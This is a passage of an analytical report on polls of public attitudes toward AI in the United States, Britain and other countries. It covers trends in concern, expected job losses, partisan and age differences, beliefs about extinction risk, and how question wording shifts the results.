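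Gallup's surveys with Bentley University show a different trend. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. The rise since 2025 therefore only returned the share to about its 2023 level. Among adults under 30, however, the share reached a clear high of 47% in 2026, compared with 30% in 2023 and 27% in 2024, which is consistent with Pew's findings.

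The polls also agree that more Americans now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Pew found that the share of adults expecting fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Gallup, which asks about the next ten years, found a rise from 73% to 79% between 2025 and 2026. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, and the share who feared for their own jobs rose from 21% to 30%. The levels aren't comparable across pollsters, but the increase is probably real, because all three found it by repeating their own questions, and it is the best-supported recent trend in American opinion on AI.

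Greater use of AI has not made Americans as a whole less afraid of it. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that chatbot use rose substantially after summer 2024, and Gallup found that the share of Americans who call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% to 70% in two years. If the deficit model were right, or Kyle's theory that trepidation turns into exhilaration, concern should have fallen over this period. Heavy users in the Chapman survey worry less than other people, but that may only be because calm people use AI more. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 48% of people who use AI every day say they are worried about it. Some new users may have relaxed while others became more anxious, which these averages would not show.

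### Party, age and sex

Democrats have only recently become more worried about AI than Republicans. In Rutgers surveys from late 2024 and August 2026, the share of Democrats who had confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44%, while the share of Republicans rose from 45% to 56%. Overall confidence barely changed. A likely reason for the reversal is that Trump, who returned to office between the surveys, has opposed slowing AI down, and partisans often follow their leaders on subjects they haven't thought much about.

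The size of the party gap depends on the question. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious in a poll for *The Economist* from 18 to 21 September. According to Labow, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. But on Politico's question about the destruction of humanity, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate chance, a gap of only ten points.

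Republicans and Democrats also want similar things from the government. AP-NORC found little difference between them on the importance of human control and of protecting workers, and Rutgers found that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans want strict regulation of AI. They differ more on the environment. In a 2025 poll, 37% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans thought AI would do more to hurt than help the environment, according to *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, published by the University of Chicago's energy policy institute (EPIC).

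Surveys differ on whether younger or older Americans worry more about AI. In Pew's 2026 survey, people aged 65 and over were the most concerned group, but 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, compared with 63% of those aged 65 and over. AP-NORC found more worry about AI's pace among people under 30 than among those over 60, whereas YouGov's *More expect artificial intelligence (AI) to affect economy negatively than positively* (2026) found that adults under 45 were more likely than older people to think the pace was about right (28% against 18%). YouGov's May poll might help explain these mixed results. Young adults were more likely than older adults to worry that AI would replace jobs they depend on, but also more likely to believe that its economic gains would benefit everyone.

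Women seem to be more cautious than men. In a Fox News poll from December 2025, eight in ten voters preferred developing AI carefully over advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Women, Democrats and voters under 30 were more likely to prefer caution, and so were mothers compared with fathers.

### AI as a voting issue

Despite all this concern, no more than 1% of Americans named advancing technology as one of the country's main problems in Gallup's monthly open-ended question up to July. Those polls came before the September warnings, so they can't show whether the warnings made AI more prominent in people's minds.

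A closed question produced a higher but still modest figure. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine *The Argument* ran from 29 May to 3 June. Only 6% listed AI among their top two issues. Jain thinks the danger will stay theoretical for most voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then change very quickly. There is a hint of this in the survey, where voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two where AI has already had the most effect.

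The debate over AI in the November midterm campaign was largely about data centres. As early as March, The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) called their construction one of the most potent AI-related battles of the midterms, and by October data centres were prominent in several major races. AI investors and executives also spent tens of millions of dollars to elect candidates friendly to the industry. A voter angry about a data centre may be thinking mainly of her electricity bill, and might well tell Gallup that the country's most important problem is the cost of living. The 6% and the 1% could therefore understate how much AI matters in elections.

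Voters also had little reason to choose a party for its AI policy. In AP-NORC's September poll, 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue and 21% the Republicans. Another 39% trusted neither party and most of the rest trusted both equally, so more than half of Americans saw no difference between the parties on AI. A person could consider AI a grave danger and still vote on other issues because she didn't expect the election to affect it.

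These polls all came before the vote on 3 November, so they show what worried people during the campaign, not what decided their votes. An exit poll could measure what decided their votes if it listed data centres separately from AI and from the cost of living.

### Do Americans ignore existential risk?

The assumption that Americans ignore the idea of AI threatening human survival is wrong if "ignore" means "dismiss." Only about a quarter of adults told Quinnipiac that they were not concerned about this threat, and only about a fifth told Politico that the risk was very small or nonexistent. In *The Argument*'s survey, 27% of voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. That poll came before the September warnings, so the belief can't simply be a reaction to them.

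The warnings may not have changed Americans' general view of AI much either. Quinnipiac asked in both March and September whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's daily lives. In March, 55% said more harm, according to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), and in September 53% did. This is evidence, though not very strong, against Huang's and Sacks's theory that talk of doom turns people against AI. People may think about extinction separately from their daily lives, and warnings repeated over several years could have had their effect before March.

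The assumption does better if it means that existential risk has little influence on Americans' political priorities. A quarter of all voters in *The Argument*'s survey thought extinction likely but did not put AI among their top two issues. This leaves about 2% who both thought extinction likely and ranked AI that high. Since 6% of all voters ranked AI that high, the other 4% must be people who did not think extinction likely. The two groups then compare as follows:

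Thought extinction likely: 2 / 27 = about 7% ranked AI in their top two

Did not think it likely: 4 / 73 = about 5% ranked AI in their top two

The difference is too slight to mean anything when the figures are so small and rounded. Believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to have made almost no difference to whether a voter treated AI as a leading issue. This is stranger than the low overall figure, and it gives some support to Trippenbach and colleagues, who argue that existential risk doesn't move people to act.

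Jain's title says that these voters "don't care", but a list of two issues can't show this. Someone might rank AI third, or might care a great deal and feel powerless. Ron Theusch, the truck driver, brought up the film *The Terminator* when he talked to Ortutay and Sanders about AI, though his main worry was his job. He said that people relate to the film, then said of AI's future, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". That sense of helplessness could also explain why people who believe in an AI catastrophe don't base their vote on it.

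Many people may also not hold the belief firmly. When a pollster raises human extinction, "somewhat concerned" is an easy answer that commits respondents to nothing. Quinnipiac's wording was that AI "could potentially" threaten survival, so someone who puts the chance at one in a hundred could sincerely be concerned. Politico's "moderate" has no number attached, so it might mean 5% to one respondent and 40% to another. The 38% who told Quinnipiac they were very concerned are better evidence of strong feeling than the 73% in its headline, although they too only had to choose a stronger word.

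Quinnipiac came closer to testing the strength of people's views when it asked whether AI companies should be required to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 86% supported the requirement. But most respondents would hardly notice slower development, and many of them wanted it anyway. A better test would ask whether people would accept higher taxes or a delay to new medicines in return for a lower risk, and how often they had thought about the risk in the week before the poll.

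## Polls in other countries

Americans worry about AI more than people in most other countries do. Between January and June 2025, Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries its question about concern and excitement. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that half of Americans and half of Italians were mainly concerned, compared with a 25-country median of 34%. Pew surveyed 5,023 Americans for this question and 28,333 people elsewhere, by telephone in most of the richer countries and face to face in Israel and the poorer ones.

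The table gives percentages for some of these countries. "No answer" is what remains after adding up the first three columns.

| Country | More concerned | Both equally | More excited | No answer | Has heard a lot about AI | Trusts own country to regulate AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 38 | 10 | 2 | 47 | 44 |
| Italy | 50 | 37 | 12 | 1 | 45 | 37 |
| Brazil | 48 | 37 | 10 | 5 | 22 | 36 |
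| United Kingdom | 39 | 46 | 13 | 2 | 41 | 57 |
| Kenya | 31 | 43 | 17 | 9 | 12 | 54 |
| Germany | 29 | 53 | 17 | 1 | 51 | 70 |
| Japan | 28 | 55 | 16 | 1 | 53 | 41 |
| Nigeria | 24 | 36 | 20 | 20 | 17 | 46 |
| Israel | 21 | 34 | 29 | 16 | 36 | 72 |
| India | 19 | 39 | 16 | 26 | 14 | 89 |
| South Korea | 16 | 61 | 22 | 1 | 21 | 55 |

Few of the less worried countries are enthusiastic about AI. Israel and South Korea were the only two of the 25 countries where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned, and most South Koreans were equally excited and concerned. India's figure for concern is low partly because a quarter of Indians surveyed gave no answer. Among those who answered, 26% were mainly concerned, still about half the American figure.

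China was not in the survey. At Davos, Sacks cited another survey, in which 83% of Chinese respondents saw AI as more beneficial than harmful. Those respondents answered a different question, so their answers can't be added to the table.

### Richer and poorer countries

In 2025, Pew found only a small difference in concern about AI between high-income and middle-income countries. The median share of people who were mainly concerned was 36% in the 16 high-income countries and 31% in the nine middle-income ones. Brazil and India, both middle-income, differed by 29 points.

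Pew returned to the subject in 2026 with a survey of 37 countries. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, reports that concern had grown in some places and was especially widespread in high-income countries. Southern (2026), in *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*, reports the same of the expectation that AI will reduce the number of jobs. One plausible reason is that rich countries have more of the office work that today's AI can do.

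Job loss is the fear that recurs most clearly across countries. Pew found it in its 37-country survey, along with pessimism about economic inequality. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* describes a nine-country poll. In most of the countries, a majority expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates. Respondents were also pessimistic about AI's effect on the news media and on older people, but fairly hopeful about its effect on health care.

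Five days after Pew published its 2026 results, Gallup published a survey of 37 countries that appears to contradict Pew's findings. Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, concludes that optimism outweighs concern, although worry is high in Western countries. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports that more adults expressed positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of the 37 countries. In Pew's 2025 survey, by contrast, the concerned outnumbered the excited in 23 of 25 countries.

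The Pew and Gallup results can both be right. A Kenyan student may like AI and still expect it to eliminate jobs. Pew's question also has a middle option, which a median of 42% chose in 2025. If most of those people would call their feelings positive when asked in another way, that would easily explain Gallup's result. The two organisations may also have surveyed rather different countries. A company leader can cite a large, recent international survey to support either the view that the world welcomes AI or the view that it dreads AI.

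Public First, a British research firm, polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Zhang and Johnson report in *AI becomes a top global concern* that just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration. Far fewer Americans, 1% or less, mention technology when Gallup asks for the country's main problem, but Gallup's question is open-ended, and Public First asked about the future.

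### Britain

Britain is slightly above the median for concern in Pew's table, but it looks much more anxious in the Ipsos AI Monitor, a repeated international survey. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that in a round covering 32 countries, 62% of Britons said products and services using AI made them nervous, compared with an average of 50%, and 29% of Britons said they were excited.

General questions like these hide large differences between uses of AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute asked about eight uses separately in the second wave of their British survey, between 25 October and 24 November 2024. They surveyed 3,513 people from a randomly recruited panel, 222 of them by telephone, and oversampled people with low incomes, people with few digital skills, and people from Black and Asian backgrounds. These are the results for six of the uses.

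| Use of AI | Beneficial | Concerning | Most common specific worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition in policing | 91% | 39% | Police rely on it too much (57%) |
| Large language models | 63% | 47% | People get worse at solving problems (66%) |
| Robotic care assistants | 55% | 58% | Loss of human contact (82%) |
| Assessing eligibility for welfare | 47% | 59% | Officials rely on it too much (60%) |
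| Driverless cars | 45% | 75% | Unreliability (69%) |
| Mental health chatbots | 36% | 63% | Loss of human contact (68%) |

Many people called the same use both beneficial and concerning. Even for spotting cancer on a scan, which 86% thought beneficial, 64% worried that doctors would rely on the technology at the expense of their own judgment. Respondents chose their worries from a different list for each use, so the percentages in the last column aren't strictly comparable. Still, job cuts ranked only third among worries about care robots, at 53%. Loss of human contact was a much larger worry, which a general finding that the British fear for their jobs would not reveal.

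The order of these preferences may be fairly similar across countries. A 2022 study by the Tony Blair Institute, using survey data from 26 countries, found the strongest support for AI in medical diagnosis and policing, and more resistance to it in welfare and the courts.

Opinion also varies within Britain. Facial recognition in policing concerned 57% of Black respondents and 52% of Asian respondents, compared with 39% of the whole population. Only 198 Black people took part, which gives a margin of error of about seven points by the basic formula, but the gap between them and the whole population is 18 points. The two groups are not simply more suspicious of technology, since 80% of each thought large language models beneficial, well above the national figure.

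People with few digital skills were less concerned than average about large language models (38% against 47%) but also much less likely to see any benefit in them (41% against 63%). Many of them may have no strong view, like the "indifferent" Americans Bao and colleagues identified. Some of the low concern in India and Nigeria could also be due to people having no strong view.

Concern rose between the survey's two waves for every use of AI included in both. The share concerned about AI in welfare decisions rose from 44% in 2022–23 to 59% in the second wave, while the perceived benefits hardly changed. The second wave added Northern Ireland and sampled differently, so the institutes treat the rise as only indicative.

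In mid-2025 the Tony Blair Institute, which wants the UK to adopt AI faster, commissioned Ipsos to survey 3,727 adults. Gilbert and Zandermann (2025), in *What the UK Thinks About AI*, report that 39% saw AI mainly as a risk to the economy and 20% mainly as an opportunity. More people, 59%, saw it as a risk to national security. Answers were much more evenly split when people were asked about themselves. Among those aged 45 to 54, for example, 29% saw AI mainly as a risk to them personally and 27% as an opportunity. Gilbert and Zandermann nevertheless write that the British generally "view AI as much of a risk as an opportunity". That fits the personal answers but understates concern about the economy, where about twice as many people saw a risk as saw an opportunity.

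The most recent of the three British studies has the bleakest results. The polling firm Opinium surveyed 2,000 adults between 16 and 29 April 2026, with separate samples of young people, students and employers. According to King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), 41% of the public were afraid of AI, 57% expected it to cause widespread unemployment and 22% expected it to destroy jobs fast enough to cause civil unrest. Among workers, 69% were worried about the economic effects of job losses, but only 38% were worried about losing their own job to AI. In the Tony Blair Institute's poll, just under 2% of people expected to lose their job to AI within a year. The last two figures are compatible, because people can worry about losing a job without expecting to lose it in the next 12 months.

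Participants in the King's College London study also guessed what share of British workers have jobs containing tasks that AI could perform or improve. The median guess was 35%, half the International Monetary Fund's estimate of 70%. Correcting this mistake seems at least as likely to frighten people as to reassure them, whereas the deficit model implies that it would make them less afraid.

Elena Simperl, who directs the university's AI institute, said in response to the results that the British public "isn't asking us to slow down on AI" and that people want more of these tools. The first claim is defensible. Two thirds of the public wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development, but accepting a delay is different from asking for one. The second claim is harder to reconcile with the finding that 48% would rather avoid AI-based technologies altogether. More people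 did expect to use AI in future than not, by 43% to 26%, though they may feel they have little choice. If Simperl misjudged public opinion, it was not for lack of data, since she was commenting on the survey itself.

### Does fear fall as people learn about AI?

British evidence is consistent with Kyle's claim that people lose their trepidation once they use AI, but does not prove it. Among workers who used generative AI at least weekly in their jobs, 26% saw it as a risk to society, compared with 56% of those who had not used it in the past year. Gilbert and Zandermann found that frequent users were still more optimistic after adjusting for age, income, education and other characteristics. They acknowledge that the relationship may be circular, since people who like AI are more likely to use it. Adjusting for age or income cannot remove that problem.

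Across the 25 countries Pew surveyed, more people tended to be concerned about AI where more had heard a lot about it. The correlation, which can run from −1 to +1, is +0.36, or +0.23 if people who gave no answer are left out. If knowing about AI calmed whole populations, the correlation would be negative. With so few countries, chance could have produced either figure, but neither supports the calming theory.

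Yet within many of these countries, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to be excited about it. In South Korea, 39% of them were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. An invented example shows how both patterns can exist at once. In country A, 80% of people know a lot about AI. Half of them are worried, as are 60% of everyone else. In country B, only 20% know a lot. Of these, 20% are worried, as are 30% of everyone else. The national figures are then:

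Country A: 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 60 = 52% worried

Country B: 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 30 = 28% worried

In each country, the people who know more are ten points less worried, but country A, where people are better informed overall, is 24 points more worried. Something else about country A, perhaps its kinds of jobs or its newspapers, makes everyone there more anxious. Likewise, if Pew had found less concern in better-informed countries, that would not have shown that information reassures people, because wealth could have produced both the knowledge and the calm. A government that expects AI to be popular may also promote it harder, in which case low fear leads to greater use.

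Concern about AI correlates more strongly with trust in government than with awareness of AI. Across countries, the correlation between the share of people who trust their own country to regulate AI and the share who are mainly concerned is −0.51, or −0.42 without India, where trust is unusually high. In Greece, where concern is high and trust is the lowest, 51% of people who are mainly excited about AI trust the country to regulate it, compared with 16% of those who are mainly concerned. These results fit Amodei's explanation, that the public's problem with AI is a lack of trust, better than Kyle's. But the correlation with trust has the same weaknesses as the one with awareness. Greeks might distrust their government for reasons unrelated to technology, and people who dislike AI may doubt that anyone could regulate it.

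### Problems of comparing countries

Online polls miss the people with the least experience of the internet. In autumn 2024, Ipsos (2025) surveyed 21,043 adults in 21 countries for Google through online panels, including about 1,000 each in India, Nigeria and Brazil. When Pew interviewed Nigerians face to face a few months later, 32% had never heard or read anything about AI. In India, fewer than half had heard even a little. Few people who know so little about AI are likely to have joined an online panel.

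In many countries, polls that leave out people who are online less often make the population look less concerned about AI than it is. Among Greeks who were online almost constantly, 20% were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 52% of those online less often. A poll that reached only the first group would put Greek concern at 20% instead of 47%. In the poorest countries, it is harder to guess whether an online panel would overstate or understate concern, because many of the people it misses would have given no answer.

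People who don't use AI may not give meaningful answers about it, even when interviewed face to face. Gallup tested its AI questions before adding them to its 2026 World Poll and found that many people who knew of AI but didn't use it gave reasoned answers. It still planned to monitor how well this group understood the questions in the full survey.

A subtler problem is that translation makes answers harder to compare. The English word "concerned" covers anything from mild unease to serious worry, and the French word that looks most like it, *concerné*, means "affected". If the translator chooses a slightly stronger or weaker word, the result will change. This may explain part of YouGov's finding that people in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States are more negative about AI than people in five Western European countries, since the first group mostly read the same English questions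 and the second read translations. But wording can't explain all the differences between countries, because Britons and Americans both answered Pew's question in English and were still 11 points apart.

Some people agree with almost any statement a pollster offers them, and this habit is more common in some countries than in others. It affects the AI Monitor, which asks whether people agree that AI products make them nervous and, separately, that AI products make them excited. Suppose the habit adds *h* points to both answers in a given country. Subtracting one from the other removes it:

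(nervous + *h*) − (excited + *h*) = nervous − excited

The difference is 33 points (62 − 29) for Britain, while the 32-country averages are almost equal, so the habit of agreeing with statements can't explain why the British look unusually nervous. It also explains little of what the King's College London study found. In that survey, 56% agreed with Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, but only 25% agreed with a World Economic Forum prediction that AI would create twice as many jobs as it displaced by 2030. People who agreed with every statement would have accepted both predictions.

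International trends need as much care as international rankings. The 2025 round of the AI Monitor surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries between 21 March and 4 April. Stanford HAI reports that the share who were nervous rose by two points in a year to 52%. The list of countries has changed over the years, and such a change can move an average by two points even if nobody's opinion changes. A change of method can also make results hard to compare over time. Ipsos changed how it surveys India for another of its polls, *What Worries the World* (2026), and the April 2026 edition does not compare the new Indian figures with earlier ones.

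### Generalising from the United States

Americans' views on AI are a better guide to how many people in other countries are excited about it than to how many are worried. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, the share of people who were mainly concerned was on average 16 points lower in the other 24 countries than in the United States, and 34 points lower in South Korea. The share who were mainly excited was only six points higher on average. People who felt both equally or gave no answer make up the rest of the difference.

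Concern about AI has risen among young Americans, but in most of the other countries surveyed in 2025, older people were clearly more concerned than younger ones. In Greece, 18% of people under 35 were mainly concerned, compared with 59% of those aged 50 and over.

Across the 25 countries, a median of 48% had little or no trust in the United States to regulate AI effectively, and a median of 60% had little or no trust in China. American politicians often describe AI as a race their country has to win against China, but people elsewhere wouldn't necessarily find an American victory reassuring. In Nigeria, 79% trusted the United States and the same share trusted China, while only 46% trusted their own government.

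## How the wording of a question changes the answer

Wording can change a poll's result even when everyone lives in the same country and answers in the same language. In April 2023, the share of Americans who seemed to fear that AI would wipe out humanity ranged from 4% to 46%, depending on how the pollster asked. Three organisations surveyed Americans about it that month: YouGov, a polling firm; Rethink Priorities, a research organisation; and the Existential Risk Observatory, which tracks public awareness of the danger.

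| What respondents did | Pollster | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rated their concern that AI would end the human race | YouGov | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| Rated how likely this was, with no time limit | YouGov | 44% very or somewhat likely |
| Rated how likely it was within 50 years | Rethink Priorities | 22% at least moderately likely |
| Rated how likely it was within 10 years | Rethink Priorities | 9% at least moderately likely |
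| Listed three possible causes of extinction in their own words | Existential Risk Observatory | 12% mentioned AI |
| Chose the single likeliest cause from a short list | Rethink Priorities | 4% chose AI |

These polls could support opposite headlines. Rethink Priorities wrote that AI "ranks low among other perceived existential threats", since 42% had chosen nuclear war. A few weeks later, 80,000 Hours, a group that gives career advice, published an article titled *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* (2023). It discusses threats on YouGov's list, such as asteroids and alien invasion.

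Both headlines are defensible, because people can be concerned about a threat without thinking it the most likely to end humanity. Suppose every American thought that nuclear war had a 10% chance of ending humanity and AI a 9% chance. Nobody would choose AI as the most likely cause, though everyone might be concerned about it. Among YouGov's respondents, AI also ranked only fifth of nine threats by level of concern, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%).

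Time limits and answer labels probably explain much of the gap between 44% and 9%. Someone thinking of the year 3000 could tell YouGov that extinction was "somewhat likely" and tell Rethink Priorities that it was not at all likely within ten years. Asking for a numerical probability avoids the problem of labels, but the answers are hard to turn back into words. In a later American survey by Rethink Priorities, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was about 15%, and the most common answer was about 1%. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) labelled 5% to 20% "unlikely" on their answer scale.

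In a separate question from Rethink Priorities, 72% of respondents said they worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects in their daily lives. None of the questions in the table measures this day-to-day worry. Pollsters rarely ask about feelings. Dreksler and colleagues report that only 4% of the questions in the AI SHARE database ask about emotions, while 88% ask what people know or believe about AI.

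Wording can also change which age group looks more afraid. In YouGov's poll, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. When Pew asked about AI in daily life that August, older people were more worried.

Merely naming a threat seems to increase concern. When YouGov asked about the end of humanity before mentioning any cause, 43% of respondents were concerned. When it asked about specific causes, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons, 46% about AI and a quarter about an alien invasion. Anyone who fears extinction from one cause also fears extinction in general, so the first figure should have been at least as high as any of the others.

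Rethink Priorities also asked respondents to guess what share of Americans would call extinction from AI within ten years at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, both above the measured 9%. Reluctance to guess extreme percentages could explain the gap. Rethink Priorities suggests another possibility, that some respondents hid their own belief for fear of seeming unhinged, in which case the 9% is too low.

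### Newer results

YouGov (2025) ran the nearest recent equivalent to the 2023 forced choice, asking 1,128 Americans in August 2025 to pick up to three likely causes of extinction. Nuclear war led with 55%, followed by climate change with 34%. AI got 16% and a zombie apocalypse 3%. The 16% can't be compared with the earlier 4%, because people could now pick AI as a second or third choice.

Two months later, YouGov asked 1,770 adults for Yahoo News how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% said somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In the mid-2026 survey that Jain describes, which also asked about likelihood, 27% of registered voters thought extinction from AI likely. Fear of AI was rising on other measures, so the different populations and wordings are a more believable explanation for the 26-point gap than a real fall in fear.

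The format may even reverse the order of two fears. Climate change easily beat AI in the pick-three question, but in another YouGov survey only a quarter of Americans thought it likely to cause extinction, about half the Yahoo figure for AI. A possible reason is that climate change is a leading fear for one part of the population. In the pick-three question, 56% of Democrats and 12% of Republicans chose it. AI looks more like a danger that many people will grant but few put first. (If Jain's 27% is nearer the truth than 53%, though, the two threats are about equally likely in the public's view.)

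Asking people to name likely causes of extinction can produce a higher or lower figure for AI than asking them to pick from a list. In summer 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down three likely causes, and estimated that 9% of the population would have mentioned AI. In YouGov's 2023 British poll, 17% picked it from a list. People may not think of AI until they see it listed, or may feel silly writing it down. But in the United States, 24% named AI unprompted in the Existential Risk Observatory's December 2025 survey, compared with 16% who picked it from YouGov's list in August 2025. The Observatory had only 300 respondents, recruited through Prolific, a website where people sign up for studies. It also asked for three answers, whereas YouGov's respondents who picked anything chose 2.3 causes on average.

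### Answer options

A pollster has to give different versions of a question to random parts of the same sample to isolate the effect of wording. YouGov did this in April 2023 with a question about a six-month pause in some AI development. Support was 57% with a plain question, 61% when the question mentioned the technology leaders who had called for a pause, and 60% when it also included their critics' arguments. Only about 333 people saw each version, so a difference of up to seven points could easily be chance. The test rules out a large effect of these particular arguments, but not a modest one.

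Rethink Priorities found 51% support for a pause, nine points below the figure for YouGov's balanced version. The neutral option in the Rethink Priorities poll, which 20% chose, explains little of this gap. Among people who took a side, 67% supported a pause, compared with 75% for YouGov's version, so the gap was still eight points.

The way a question describes AI can change the answer. In January 2023, Monmouth University asked Americans about AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and 9% expected more good than harm. Three months later, Rethink Priorities asked a similar question without that phrase, and 48% did. Its answer scale also had more steps between good and harm, and the share expecting an equal balance was 27 points lower than in Monmouth's poll. Even if all 27 points had moved to the "good" side, Monmouth's 9% would have risen only to 36%. The description may account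 for some of the remaining 12 points, though the samples differed too.

Middle options give whoever reports the results a lot of freedom in how to present them. Dreksler and colleagues give the example of a 2023 British government survey in which 28% thought AI had more risks than benefits, 14% thought the reverse and 43% saw an equal balance. One can say that 57% think the benefits equal or outweigh the risks, as the comparison with the UCL researchers did, or just as accurately that 71% think the risks equal or outweigh the benefits.

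Offering "about equal" and "don't know" as answers may also show how weakly people hold a favourable view. Ipsos asked Americans in 2025 whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. According to Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, 42% said yes and 41% said no. When YouGov offered both options that August, 25% chose more benefits, 36% more drawbacks, 20% "about equal" and 19% "don't know". The favourable share was 17 points lower than in the Ipsos poll, while the unfavourable share was only five points lower.

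A tendency to agree with statements would produce this pattern. But YouGov asked about AI's effect on society and Ipsos about products, so comparing the two polls can't show whether that tendency is the cause. To test for it, a pollster could give half the sample the opposite statement, that AI has more drawbacks than benefits. If 42% agreed with the original and 60% with its opposite, the total would exceed 100%, so some people would have to be agreeing with whichever statement they read. Reversing the order of the answers for half the sample would show whether people favour the first one they see.

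A percentage means something different when people can choose several answers. In spring 2026, YouGov (2026) asked Americans to select every word that described their feelings about AI, and 47% chose "concerned." Pew's figure for the same year is close, at 52%, but it counts only people who said they were more concerned than excited. YouGov's figure could also include people who were more excited than concerned.

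### Does reading about extinction distract people from present harms?

Critics of AI safety research say that talk of existential risk distracts people from AI's immediate harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific. They surveyed 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

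One group read five news headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as an existential threat to humanity. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items to read like the *New York Times*. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the ratings of people who read about existential risk differed from the control group's.

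| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
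| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

P is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with the usual threshold of 0.05, three or four of those would pass by chance.

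If the headlines distracted people, the effects on immediate harm should be negative. Five of the six are positive, though most are too small to distinguish from zero. The sixth, a fall of 0.42 in Study 2, narrowly misses the threshold for significance. A defender of the distraction theory could fairly cite it, but Study 3 was meant to replicate it and didn't. Study 3's unadjusted P of 0.45 implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which makes a fall as large as the one in Study 2 unlikely.

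The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people dismiss bias or misinformation. They are weaker evidence about the effects of years of news coverage, since participants read five items and answered in the same survey. The samples were balanced by gender and ideology but were not random samples of either country. Participants also didn't have to choose between worries, so the experiments don't show whether the headlines would change which issue a person would raise in a single letter to their representative. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the results also leave open whether talk of extinction affects funding and the attention of regulators.

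Warnings did make people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, which gives Huang and Sacks some support. But the effect was about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and even people who had just read the warnings rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. The paper's abstract says respondents were "much more concerned" about immediate risks, which is a little stronger than the questions support, because participants rated the potential impact of the two kinds of harm about equally.

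### What people take "AI" to mean

In *'Scary Robots'*, a quarter of British respondents thought AI meant robots. That confusion may not have distorted polls much at the time. Dreksler and colleagues cite a 2018 study that asked which applications used "AI", "robots" or both, and the choice of term made little difference to the answers. The larger problem now may be that people think of different effects of AI when they judge it.

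Second Raven blames this for the apparent conflict between Ipsos, which found Americans evenly split in 2025, and Pew, which found far more concern than excitement. On 30 October 2025 it put the Ipsos statement to 500 American adults, and an AI interviewer then asked what they had been thinking of. Most had generative AI tools such as ChatGPT in mind, while others thought of search engines, fitness trackers or something futuristic. Only 36% had considered any effects on society, and those people gave very different answers.

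| What respondents considered | More benefits than drawbacks | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Only effects on individuals | 62% | 10% |
| At least some effects on society | 31% | 39% |

Second Raven concludes that these frames "entirely" determined the answers. The interviews can't establish that, because people explained themselves after answering. A man who dislikes AI for another reason might mention job losses because they make a respectable argument. A better test would ask a random half of the sample about AI's effects "on you" and the other half about its effects "on society". The Tony Blair Institute's British results, in which people were gloomier about the economy than about themselves, suggest that this test would find a difference.

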